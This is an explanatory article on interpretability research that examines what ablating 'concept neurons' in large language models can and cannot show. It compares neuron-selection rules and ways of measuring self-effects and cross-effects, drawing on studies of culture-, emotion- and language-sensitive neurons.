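# Self-deactivation and cross-deactivation tests of concept neurons in large language models: what they show and what they cannot show

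## Neurons, concepts and the logic of switching neurons off

Self-deactivation and cross-deactivation are two measurements from one experiment on a large language model. Researchers look for neurons in a trained model that respond more to one kind of input, such as angry speech or questions about Bulgaria, than to others. They switch those neurons off and measure how much worse the model becomes at handling that kind of input (self-deactivation) and the other kinds (cross-deactivation). When nearly all the decline is on the kind of input used to select the neurons, researchers offer the result as causal evidence that the neurons encode the corresponding concept.

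The experiment is part of interpretability research, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some of this research consists only of recording which neurons are active on which inputs. Switching neurons off is an intervention, so it can rule out coincidences that recording cannot. How much it can rule out depends on what a neuron in a language model is and what is lost when its activity is set to zero.

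### Where the neurons are

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words, and in some models pieces of an image or a recording) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so that after layer i the vector is

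r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a is the output of the attention block and m the output of the feed-forward block. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. At the top of the stack the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

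The neurons are in the feed-forward block. In its older form, the block multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. The numbers between the two multiplications form the hidden layer, and a neuron is one coordinate of that layer. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models with this older design. Each neuron in OPT has its own row in the second matrix, and an active neuron adds that row, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. OPT's nonlinear function, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, so an inactive neuron adds nothing.

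Newer models mostly use a gated version called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it. A SwiGLU block computes two numbers per neuron instead of one. Leaving out constant terms, and writing x for the incoming vector and U, V and W for three learned matrices:

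u = xU, v = xV
g = SiLU(u)
output = (g ⊙ v)W

The sign ⊙ means that the block multiplies the two lists entry by entry. SiLU(u) is u times σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For large positive u, SiLU(u) is close to u, and for large negative u it is close to zero. The list g is the gate, which regulates how much of v gets through.

Researchers study hidden-layer coordinates rather than those of the residual stream because a single coordinate of the stream has no special standing. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and have a model that behaves identically. In the hidden layer, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this difference matters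 in practice. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and needed about a hundred times fewer hidden-layer neurons than coordinates of the block's output to account for the behaviour. With a better scoring method, around 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely.

### What zeroing a gate removes

The output of a SwiGLU block is a sum with one term per neuron. Neuron n contributes gₙ · vₙ · wₙ, where wₙ is its row of W. The row sets a direction in the residual stream, and the product gₙ · vₙ sets how far and which way the neuron pushes along it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can add its direction on one input and subtract it on another. If u is 2, the gate is about 1.76, so the neuron adds 5.28 times its row when v is 3 and subtracts the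 same amount when v is −3. A neuron whose gate looks closed can also write to the residual stream. At u = −1 the gate is about −0.27, and with v = 3 the neuron writes −0.81 times its row.

Ablation, or deactivation, replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value while the model runs. In the studies that gave the test its name, researchers set gₙ to zero at every token position. The product is then zero whatever v is, so the neuron's term drops out of the sum. The list of neurons they ablate together is called a mask. The model's weights don't change, so removing the mask restores the original model. The other neurons in the block still contribute their own terms, but every later layer receives a different residual stream, so unmasked neurons in those layers may respond differently. A drop in accuracy therefore measures the combined effect of losing the masked neurons and of the changes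 this causes in the rest of the network.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is only one way to switch it off. Zero is the ordinary resting state of a ReLU neuron, but a SwiGLU neuron has no such clear resting state, and *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) argues that setting its activation to zero does not necessarily turn it off. Arora and colleagues mainly replaced the neuron's activation with its average, and warn that zeroing, though simpler, can push a network into states it does not normally enter.

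### The test and its names

A hypothetical model that recognises emotions in recordings gets 80 per cent of the angry ones and 75 per cent of the sad ones right. The angry recordings and the sad recordings are two classes, groups of inputs that stand in for the concepts of anger and sadness. A selector, a rule that scores neurons by how strongly they seem tied to a class, produces one mask from each class. Ablating the anger mask lowers accuracy to 60 per cent on anger and 74 per cent on sadness. Ablating the sadness mask lowers it to 79 per cent on anger and 58 per cent on sadness. The class used to produce a mask is its source class, and the class used to test the model is the evaluation class. The change in accuracy is called a self-effect when the two classes are the same (−20 points for anger and −17 for sadness) and a cross-effect when they differ (−1 point for each mask). Subtracting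 the average cross-effect from the self-effect gives a self-cross gap of −19 points for the anger mask and −16 for the sadness mask.

Researchers need both masks to interpret the result. With only the anger mask, the result might mean that anger is the more fragile class, the first to suffer from any damage. But in that case the sadness mask should also impair anger, and it leaves anger almost intact.

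*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, October 2025) defined the terms self-deactivation and cross-deactivation. The study tested three models that answer questions about images, using 25 cultures, most of which were pairings of a country and a language in an existing question set. The class "Ireland–Irish", for example, comprised 326 multiple-choice questions, each with an image. All the questions were in English, to lower the risk of finding neurons for a language instead of a culture. Each mask contained 1 per cent of the neurons in the language part of the model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that was about 5,300 of the roughly 530,000 neurons that the paper's figures imply. The test therefore shows the effect of deactivating "culture-sensitive neurons" as a group, but not what any one of them does.

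Three months later, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) applied both terms to emotion in speech in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, using masks of 0.5 per cent in most of their experiments.

The comparison predates the terms "self-deactivation" and "cross-deactivation". *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (March 2025) reports, for every pair of languages, how much the model's ability to predict text in one language changes when the neurons for the other are switched off. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) varies the number of neurons instead of fixing it. It ablates increasingly large sets to test whether accuracy on the neurons' own task falls before accuracy on unrelated tasks, which happened in ten of twelve cases.

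### Five meanings of "these neurons encode the concept"

A researcher who concludes that certain neurons encode anger may be making any of five claims:

1. The neurons' activity differs between angry recordings and others.
2. An observer can read from their activity whether a recording is angry.
3. The model's behaviour on angry recordings depends on them.
4. That dependence is specific to anger: the model's handling of other classes does not depend on them, or depends on them much less.
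5. The model uses them as its representation of anger.

A difference in activity is the weakest of these, and it is usually present because the selector picks neurons by that difference. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". The most permissive usage it finds requires only that an internal state carry information about something. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a great many neurons encode anger, which can be shown without switching any of them off.

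Reading the class from the neurons requires more than a difference in average activity, because two classes can differ slightly on average and still overlap so much that no single recording can be identified. The format of the information also matters. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that a simple readout cannot extract. Researchers usually test for readability by training a linear classifier, which only weights and sums activations, to predict the class.

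Baker and colleagues state explicitly that decoding information from a model does not show whether the model uses it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that for linguistic attributes, the information neurons encode differs from the information a model uses. A neuron's activity can also mislead more directly about its function. In the largest OPT model they studied, Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 neurons that each fire only for one token or a handful of tokens, typically variants of a single word. Over 80 per cent of such neurons help to remove the word that triggers them, because what they add to the residual stream points away from it. A neuron that is active during angry speech could similarly be helping to remove anger.

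Ablation tests whether a model's performance depends on particular neurons. If accuracy on anger falls by 20 points when the neurons in the anger mask are switched off, then the model's performance on those recordings depended on those neurons, at least under that way of ablating them. The neurons may still not be active mainly on anger. A neuron that fires equally on everything can be needed to process speech at all, and ablating it would lower accuracy on anger and sadness alike. Measuring cross-effects can detect this, but only for the classes in the comparison. Ablating an anger mask might spare sadness and joy but damage the model's recognition of sarcasm, which would go unnoticed if nobody tested for it.

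So the test bears directly on dependence and its specificity. The dispute is over whether such dependence shows representation, and philosophers have their own reasons for thinking that much more is needed. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) takes up the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine-learning researchers apply the word "representation" to any causal link between input and output. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards the feature; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets all four when someone navigates by it, but would not if its owner could use it only to mop up spilled milk.

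Yetman remarks in passing that a pair of glasses, like a map of Toronto, enables a traveller to navigate. Without the glasses, their owner gets lost in the streets but follows a conversation as well as before. Ablating the glasses therefore has a large self-effect and a small cross-effect, even though they represent nothing about Toronto. The map differs because altering it changes the route in ways that fit its content. If the station is moved on the map, the traveller turns up at the wrong corner. Yetman accordingly looks for interventions that change behaviour in ways appropriate to the supposed content. Removal alone is poorly suited to this, because removing either the map or the glasses can leave the traveller lost.

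There is no agreed standard for when neurons represent something. Jacqueline Harding, whose criteria Yetman discusses, also requires that a representation be capable of being wrong, so that the neurons for anger could signal anger in response to a calm recording. Yetman drops that requirement, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any single concept of representation would satisfy even all of them. A claim that neurons "encode" something can therefore be trivially true or very ambitious, depending on the standard the writer has in mind.

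The two studies that established the terms move between these readings. In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons with a relative preference for certain cultures, "without implying that these neurons are exclusively dedicated to culture". Most of their wording is consistent with that, but by the end they take the results to suggest that cultural knowledge is "at least in part encoded locally". The emotion study goes further and infers "compact, emotion-sensitive functional units" from selective damage. Selective damage is compatible with such units, but also with neurons that respond to a raised voice, which a model might need for recognising anger and hardly at all for recognising sadness.

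## How the neurons to be switched off are chosen

The selector determines whether an anger mask contains neurons for anger, for raised voices or for speech in general. The culture and emotion studies compared the same four selectors, all based on a single statistic, how often each neuron's gate is positive. Only two regularly produced masks that mainly damaged the source class.

### From recorded gates to firing probabilities

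In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues first ran each unaltered model on 5,178 of the 10,374 questions and set the rest aside for the ablation tests. They recorded the gate g of every neuron in the language part of the model at every token position, including those that stand for pieces of the image but excluding padding and special markers. Then they discarded every question the model had got wrong.

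For a neuron n and a class c, let K(n, c) be the number of token positions in the remaining items at which the gate is positive, and T(c) the total number of positions in those items. The neuron's firing probability for the class is

P(n, c) = K(n, c) / T(c).

A value of 0.30 means that the gate was positive at 30 per cent of the positions. SiLU(u) always has the same sign as u, so counting positive gates gives the same result as counting positive values of u.

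A scoring rule turns these probabilities into a score for each neuron and class. Zhao and colleagues ranked the neurons of all layers in a single list and took the top 1 per cent as the mask. In the emotion study, they tried several mask sizes and settled on 0.5 per cent, because larger masks did more damage to the other classes as well as to the source class. Within each study, every class gets a mask of the same size, even if the model has no neurons that are strongly selective for it.

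Wrong answers are discarded because activations from failed attempts would add noise. But this also ties a mask to what the model already does well, and leaves few questions for building the mask where the model does badly. Pangea-7B, one of the three models in the culture study, got only 22 of the 101 Japanese questions in the selection half right. Each question has four options, so guessing would yield about 25 correct answers. Pangea's mask for Japan is therefore based on 22 questions, many of which the model may have got right by luck.

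In the emotion study, every model correctly classified at least 200 recordings of each emotion, and Zhao and colleagues capped the number so that each emotion had equally many. A different problem arises there because the filter keeps an angry recording only if the model answered "anger". A neuron that responds to angry voices and a neuron that pushes the model towards the answer "anger" can therefore have the same firing probabilities, and no rule based only on those probabilities can distinguish them.

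### The four scoring rules

The simplest rule, activation probability or LAP, uses the firing probability itself:

LAP(n, c) = P(n, c).

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a second rule, LAPE, to find neurons tied to particular languages. The letters stand for "language activation probability entropy". The rule first divides a neuron's firing probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and then computes the entropy of the result:

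p(n, c) = P(n, c) / Σ P(n, c′)
LAPE(n) = −Σ p(n, c) · log p(n, c)

Both sums run over all classes. Entropy is highest when the neuron fires equally often for every class and zero when it fires for only one, so a low value indicates selectivity. Entropy depends only on the proportions between classes, so a neuron that fires at 0.6 per cent of positions for one class and 0.1 per cent for the others gets the same entropy as one that fires at 60 and 10 per cent. To exclude neurons that are almost never active, Tang and colleagues added an activity filter that keeps only neurons whose firing probability for at least one class exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities in the model.

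Entropy is a single number per neuron and doesn't identify the class the neuron prefers, so LAPE must also assign neurons to classes. Tang and colleagues took the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each to every language for which its firing probability exceeded the threshold. In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues applied the activity filter, formed a pool of low-entropy neurons, and then selected the neurons in the pool with the highest P for each culture.

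The mean activation difference, MAD, measures how far a neuron's firing probability for one class lies from its average over all classes, in either direction:

MAD(n, c) = |P(n, c) − mean of P(n, ·)|.

Zhao and colleagues devised the fourth rule, the contrastive activation margin or ConAct, for the culture study. It looks only at the class for which the neuron fires most often and at the runner-up:

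ConAct(n, c) = highest P(n, ·) − second-highest P(n, ·), if c is the neuron's top class.

For all other classes the neuron's score is minus infinity in the culture study and zero in the emotion study.

An example with three neurons and four classes shows how far the rules can diverge. Neuron A fires on nearly everything. B fires rarely, but six times as often for class 1 as for classes 2 and 3. C fires for classes 1 and 2 and much less for the others. The scores are for class 1, with entropy in natural logarithms:

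| Neuron | P for classes 1 to 4 | LAP | Entropy | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.386 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.973 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.50, 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.154 | 0.2125 | 0.05 |

If the mask can include only one neuron, LAP selects A, MAD selects C and ConAct selects B. LAPE would also select B by entropy alone, but its other steps can change this result. In LLaMA-2 70B, one of the models that Tang and colleagues studied, the activity threshold was 0.515, which here would remove B and C and leave only A, the least selective of the three. If all three neurons pass the filter and the low-entropy pool is large enough to include both B and C, the culture study's last step selects C, because C fires more often for class 1.

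### What each rule builds into the result

LAP would also pick A for classes 2, 3 and 4. Its masks for different classes are largely the same, so ablating them cannot produce much difference between self-effects and cross-effects, however the model represents the classes. A small self-cross gap for LAP is therefore not evidence against concept neurons.

The culture study's version of LAPE has a milder form of the same problem. All 25 cultures' masks come from a pool at most five times the size of one mask, so a neuron in the pool belongs to at least five masks on average. Tang and colleagues' original procedure also lets languages share neurons. In LLaMA-2 70B it selected about 23,000 neurons, but the lists for the seven languages add up to about 34,500 entries. The lists also differ in size. English has 836 neurons and Spanish has 6,154, which affects any comparison of the damage from those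 two masks.

Because MAD uses an absolute value, it can select neurons that fire unusually rarely for a class. C has the highest score for classes 3 (0.1875) and 4 because it fires less for them than on average, and the highest score for class 2 because it fires more. If each mask held only one neuron, all four MAD masks would consist of C. Real masks draw on thousands of neurons and differ much more, but they can also include neurons that fire unusually rarely for their source class. Zeroing the gate of such a neuron reduces activity more on other classes than on the source class, which should add to the cross-effect. With only two classes, MAD fails completely because both firing probabilities are equally far from their average, so each neuron gets the same score for both classes and the two masks are identical.

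ConAct avoids this by assigning each neuron to a single class, so its masks cannot overlap as long as enough neurons have a margin for each class. But neurons like C, which serve two related classes, score poorly for both. If a model recognises anger and frustration mostly with neurons that respond to both, ConAct will leave those out and fill the anger mask with neurons that respond to anger alone. If ablating that mask doesn't impair recognition of frustration, this shows that some neurons matter for anger and not for frustration, but not that the model handles the two emotions separately.

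When masks cannot overlap, there can also be too few good candidates to fill them. All three neurons in the example fire most often for class 1, so ConAct has no candidates for the other classes. In the culture study, 25 masks of 1 per cent together cover a quarter of all the neurons, so some masks may have to include neurons whose margins are very small.

The margin also depends on which classes the researchers include. If they added a fifth class for which B fires at 0.28, B's margin would drop from 0.25 to 0.02. Zhao and colleagues merged six Indian subsets of the questions into one class and seven Spanish-speaking subsets into another. If they had kept the Indian subsets separate, a neuron that responds to India in general would have fired about equally for all six, and its margin would have been near zero.

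Their argument for ConAct started from the share of neurons whose firing probability had a standard deviation across cultures larger than its mean. This share was 12.27 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 9.57 per cent in Pangea-7B and only 0.03 per cent in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They reasoned that in the first two models a large difference from the mean might reflect a neuron's general variability rather than a preference for one culture, and that ConAct should do better there. But the statistic doesn't separate these two cases. A neuron that fires at 30 per cent of positions for one culture and at 1 per cent for each of the other 24 has a mean of 2.2 per cent and a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so it is counted in the share even though it is strongly selective for one culture.

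### What a count of positive gates leaves out

All four rules share the weaknesses of P, which ignores how strongly a neuron is active. A gate of 0.01 and a gate of 8 each add one to the count. A neuron that is active at every position, but five times as strongly on angry speech, has a firing probability of 1 for every class, so its MAD and ConAct scores are zero.

The weak activations that P counts in full are also the hardest to interpret. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how easily neurons can be recognised from samples of the text that activates them. With samples from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as the features of transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block in more interpretable units. Neurons did noticeably worse with samples from the whole range of activations. Shabalin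 and Piotrowski also recommend treating each gated neuron as two features. A strongly active neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream when v is positive and to a nearly unrelated one when v is negative, and its output has opposite signs in the two cases. A count of positive gates combines the two features.

Using magnitudes is not necessarily better. When Tang and colleagues replaced the firing probabilities in LAPE with average activation values, the masks for one language affected other languages more. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) records u only at the final token, ranks the inputs from the highest value to the lowest, and scores the neuron by its average precision, which measures how consistently inputs of the class rank near the top. This can pick up a neuron that matters only at the last position, where the model is about to answer. Such a neuron adds at most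 one to K for each item, so it has little effect on a count over all positions.

Average precision can also detect a neuron whose gate is never positive. For example, a neuron might have u = −1 on angry speech and u = −6 on everything else. Its firing probability is zero for every class, so none of the four rules can select it. But its gate is about −0.27 on angry speech and −0.01 elsewhere, so it writes to the residual stream mainly when the speaker is angry.

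Models do use this range. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the 1 per cent of neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B whose values of u over ordinary text deviate most from a bell curve. They set u to zero wherever it was negative in these neurons and left positive values unchanged. Under the usual definition of an active neuron, this changes nothing, because it affects neurons only when they count as inactive.

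The 1 per cent intervention raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, far more than the same treatment of equally many random neurons did. To get the same rise from the neurons closest to a bell curve, the researchers had to treat between 20 and 50 per cent of each layer. Only the 1 per cent intervention caused large losses on tests in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension with Llama, however, the larger intervention did more harm on all but one, a test of truthfulness. The error rate rose by about 4 percentage points with the 1 per cent intervention and about 11 with the larger one.

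Kong and colleagues found that one such neuron in an older model separates function words with similar input vectors, such as "for" and "the", by giving them different negative values. The neuron would count as inactive on both words if we only measured how often it fires.

This result shows that P can miss neurons on which a model depends, but not that neurons for emotions or cultures work in the same way. Kong and colleagues chose their neurons by the shape of a distribution. The grammatical damage was also smaller in Qwen3 than in the other two models, and several of the culture and emotion results come from Qwen models. The result also reveals a mismatch in the test, because the selector counts only positive gates, while ablation sets the gate to zero at every position and so removes negative contributions that played no part in the selection.

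### Scoring neurons by the effect of removing them

One could avoid these problems by measuring how much the model's output changes when each neuron is switched off. But this takes a lot of computation, because every neuron needs a separate run on every example.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, reduce this to one run per neuron by compressing the examples into a single vector. They run the model on texts that express a concept, 2,000 hateful comments for instance, and average the final layer's vectors over all tokens and all texts. This concept vector then goes back into the model as if it were the embedding of a word. They also compile a list of words typical of the concept. For each neuron they compute the probabilities of these words with and without it, and score the neuron by the total change:

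E(n) = Σ |log p(t) without n − log p(t) with n|,

where t runs over the words on the list. To get the probabilities they send the layer's output straight to the final word-prediction step, so the score covers only what the neuron contributes directly, and not what later layers would have done with it. The absolute value means that a neuron that suppresses hateful words can rank as high as one that promotes them.

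One experiment switched off the ten highest-scoring neurons of GPT-2 large and had the model predict the last token of ten hateful comments. The average probability of the correct token was about 0.000005. Switching off ten neurons chosen for the size of their output weights left it at 0.99, while switching off ten chosen for the size of their activation, regardless of the text's subject, reduced it to 0.007. Because all the test sentences were hateful, the experiment did not measure a cross-effect and cannot distinguish neurons for hate from neurons that the model needs to finish any sentence.

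For gender, Kavuri and colleagues used a rule that compares two classes: a neuron's "male" score is its effect on words such as "he" and "king" minus its effect on words such as "she" and "queen". They then tested whether the model gave more probability to masculine or feminine words when it read short biographies. Switching off 11 "male" neurons cut the accuracy on men from 98 to 5 per cent and raised it on women from 95 to 99. Switching off 11 "female" neurons cut the accuracy on women from 95 to 3 per cent and left it almost unchanged on men, at 97. These gaps between self-deactivation and cross-deactivation are extreme for so few neurons. But the rule picked neurons for their influence on gendered words, and the test measured the probability of gendered words, so the result may mean only that the model could no longer produce one set of words. This possibility also applies to tests that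 use emotion labels.

Using gradients takes less computation. If a is a neuron's activation and L the model's error on some text, then a · ∂L/∂a estimates how much the error would change if a went to zero. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every neuron. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranks language neurons in 17 models this way, and as a check ranks them again by the difference in their activation between languages. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) combines the sizes of the activation and the gradient in one score, with an adjustable weight between them.

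Rules that select neurons by the effect of switching them off are better at finding neurons the model depends on, but they make a large self-effect less informative because they select for it. Selecting by firing count has less of this problem, because a neuron can fire often and matter little. But any rule that favours large activations will tend to produce large effects. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares several selection rules and finds that, at every stage of training, ablation does less damage when the rule leaves out neurons whose activations are large only because of position. The paper's explanation is that ablating neurons with larger activations has larger effects.

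### Whether a good ranking finds neurons the model uses

The best-known warning about neuron rankings comes from Antverg and Belinkov and is older than all four rules in their present form. They examined a common practice in which researchers train a classifier to read a grammatical attribute, such as tense, from a model's vectors, use it to rank the neurons, and then judge the ranking by how well the same classifier does with only the top neurons. "Neurons" here means coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, which has 768 coordinates in the multilingual model Antverg and Belinkov mostly used.

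They found that the practice does not separate the quality of the ranking from that of the classifier. In some cases, one classifier did better with a random ranking, or even with its own ranking reversed, than another did with its best neurons. Self- and cross-deactivation avoid this problem because they involve no classifier.

The second pitfall is that a ranking can identify neurons that contain the information without identifying those the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov tested for this by changing neurons' values and observing the model's predictions. They compared two rankings derived from classifiers with a simple one of their own, Probeless, which scores a neuron by how much its average value differs between, say, past and present tense. Probeless is similar to MAD but compares average values instead of firing probabilities. It was usually the worst of the three at finding neurons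 from which a classifier could read the attribute, but the best at finding neurons that changed the model's predictions. This supports using simple comparisons of averages to choose which neurons to ablate.

But Antverg and Belinkov got that result by shifting neurons from their average value for one form towards their average for another, not by ablation. When they set neurons to zero instead, they could remove 200 to 400 of the 768, depending on the layer, without any effect on the output, and they saw no clear difference between the rankings. Shifting the top 50 neurons for grammatical gender in an early layer made the model mispredict 49 per cent of Spanish words, and for 37 per cent it produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1 per cent of predictions, and none in the intended way. A small self-effect can therefore mean that zeroing was the wrong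 way to disturb the neurons, even when the selector has found neurons the model uses.

Probeless also produced more errors of other kinds than the two classifier-based rankings, which suggests that many of the neurons it selected served other attributes too.

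## How self-effects and cross-effects are measured, and what studies of culture and emotion found

A selector can pick neurons that serve several classes, so the effect of one mask on one class means little by itself. Researchers therefore test every mask on every class and arrange the accuracy changes in a square matrix, with a row for each source class and a column for each evaluation class. The cell for source class s and evaluation class e is

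Δ(s, e) = accuracy on e with the mask from s − accuracy on e with no mask.

The self-effects lie on the diagonal, and every other cell is a cross-effect. Five emotions give 5 self-effects and 20 cross-effects, and 25 cultures give 25 self-effects and 600 cross-effects.

### What a single row can hide

Here is an invented matrix for two classes, in percentage points:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
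| Mask 1 | −12 | −2 |
| Mask 2 | −11 | −3 |

The self-cross gap averages only −1 across the two masks, although mask 1 looks highly selective in its own row. Mask 1 lowers class 1's score by twelve points and class 2's by only two, a gap of −10. But mask 2 lowers class 1's score by almost as much as mask 1 does, and its gap is +8.

A simple model treats each cell as a sum:

Δ(s, e) = a(s) + b(e), if s and e differ
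Δ(s, e) = a(s) + b(e) + d(e), if s and e are the same

The term a(s) is the strength of the mask, its effect on any class, and b(e) is the fragility of the class, the effect any mask has on it. Only d(e), the additional change when mask and class match, is evidence of specificity. The example fits the model exactly if the masks are equally strong, any mask lowers the score by eleven points for class 1 and two points for class 2, and a matching mask lowers it by one more point.

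A class's gap depends on which cross-effects are averaged. Averaging along the row (same mask, other classes) cancels the strength of the mask but leaves differences in fragility, which is why mask 1 looks so selective. Averaging down the column (same class, other masks) cancels fragility, and in the example it gives a gap of −1 for both classes. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) average by column in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, their study of twelve languages. Column averages can also mislead. If one mask lowers both classes' scores by ten points and the other lowers both by one point, neither mask is selective, but the column gaps are −9 and +9.

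These distortions cancel only when averaged over all classes in the whole matrix. Both methods then give the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other cells, which equals the average of d under the model.

With three or more classes, one can also estimate d for each class. If the anger mask had no specific effect on anger, its effect there should equal

Δ(anger, sadness) + Δ(joy, anger) − Δ(joy, sadness).

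The strength of the joy mask and the fragility of sadness cancel in this sum, leaving the strength of the anger mask and the fragility of anger. The difference between the measured self-effect and this prediction is an estimate of d for anger.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* applies a similar decomposition to a different matrix, which compares a model's activations on recordings with its activations on written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry". For cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, row and column offsets accounted for at least 88 per cent of the variation, while whether the labels matched accounted for less than 10 per cent. This shows that offsets can be much larger than the effect of matching labels on the diagonal, though they may not be as large in a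 matrix of accuracy changes.

The additive model doesn't account for the lower limit on accuracy. A mask that already reduces every class to guessing can't show a specific effect. The model also has no term for particular pairs of classes. If a mask lowers accuracy by ten points on one related culture and has no effect on 23 others, its average cross-effect is only −0.4 points.

### Changed answers and changed accuracy

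Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. The culture study therefore reports the flip rate, the share of questions the model answers differently with the mask than without it. Flips include changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong option to another. Only the first two kinds affect accuracy, and they offset each other.

In the culture study's tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the masks chosen by LAP, the rule that picks the most frequently active neurons, changed 17 per cent of the answers on the source culture but raised accuracy by only about 1 point. Accuracy alone therefore understates their effect. The masks chosen by ConAct, the rule that picks neurons by their margin over the runner-up class, changed 12.6 per cent of the answers and lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, so between 5.5 and 9.1 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong.

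A flip rate also needs a baseline, because even a random mask changed 4.7 per cent of Qwen's answers. ConAct masks from other cultures changed 4.3 per cent. By either measure, an average ConAct mask affected answers about other cultures roughly as much as a random set of neurons did, while its flip rate on its own culture was nearly three times as high.

### Twenty-five cultures in three vision-language models

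Zhao and colleagues asked the models to reply with the text of the correct option instead of its letter, since language models tend to favour certain letters. One question used an image of tilgul, an Indian sweet made of sesame seeds and jaggery. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly with no mask and with a random mask, but chose a wrong option with either the LAPE or the ConAct mask. Its wrong answers still followed the required format, which suggests that the masks had not damaged its ability to follow instructions.

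The table gives the average accuracy changes in percentage points. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the self-effect and the second the average cross-effect.

| Model | Random mask | LAP | LAPE | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.19 | +0.96 / +1.07 | +0.56 / +0.61 | −4.64 / −1.31 | −5.52 / −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | +1.02 | +1.00 / +0.89 | −0.74 / −0.37 | −4.20 / −1.34 | −4.33 / −0.72 |
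| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −0.50 | −2.50 / −2.74 | −4.43 / −4.44 | −1.46 / −0.53 | −1.39 / −0.63 |

ConAct produced the largest gaps in Qwen (−4.88) and Pangea (−3.61). MAD did nearly as much damage as ConAct to the source culture and about twice as much to other cultures. In Pangea, MAD's cross-effects were most noticeable between related groups, especially among African groups and among Asian groups.

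LAP's near-zero gaps are expected because its masks overlap so much. LAPE's similar gaps are harder to interpret because versions of the paper describe its selection rule differently. Overlap can explain them if the masks draw on a shared pool of low-entropy neurons. But if each neuron is assigned only to the culture for which it fires most often, the masks can't overlap, so the selected neurons must matter little or about equally for every culture. The versions also differ on MAD, which compares firing probabilities in one version and the average size of positive activations in another.

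LLaVA shows almost no selectivity with any rule. LAPE's masks lowered its score by more than four points, but which culture the masks came from made no difference. ConAct's gap was −0.76, and its flip rate was 9.6 per cent on the source culture, compared with 7.6 per cent on the others and 7.0 per cent with a random mask. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may store cultural knowledge more diffusely. But LLaVA had hardly any neurons whose firing probability varied strongly between cultures relative to its average, so the selectors had few suitable neurons to choose from. Its cultural knowledge could be stored in a compact set of neurons that differ between cultures in how strongly they fire, or in attention heads, which the study did not examine.

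The table's two successes and one failure also don't come from three independent trials, because the two models in which ConAct worked are closely related. Pangea is built on Qwen2-7B, the direct predecessor of the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL. Only LLaVA comes from a different family.

### What the culture averages conceal

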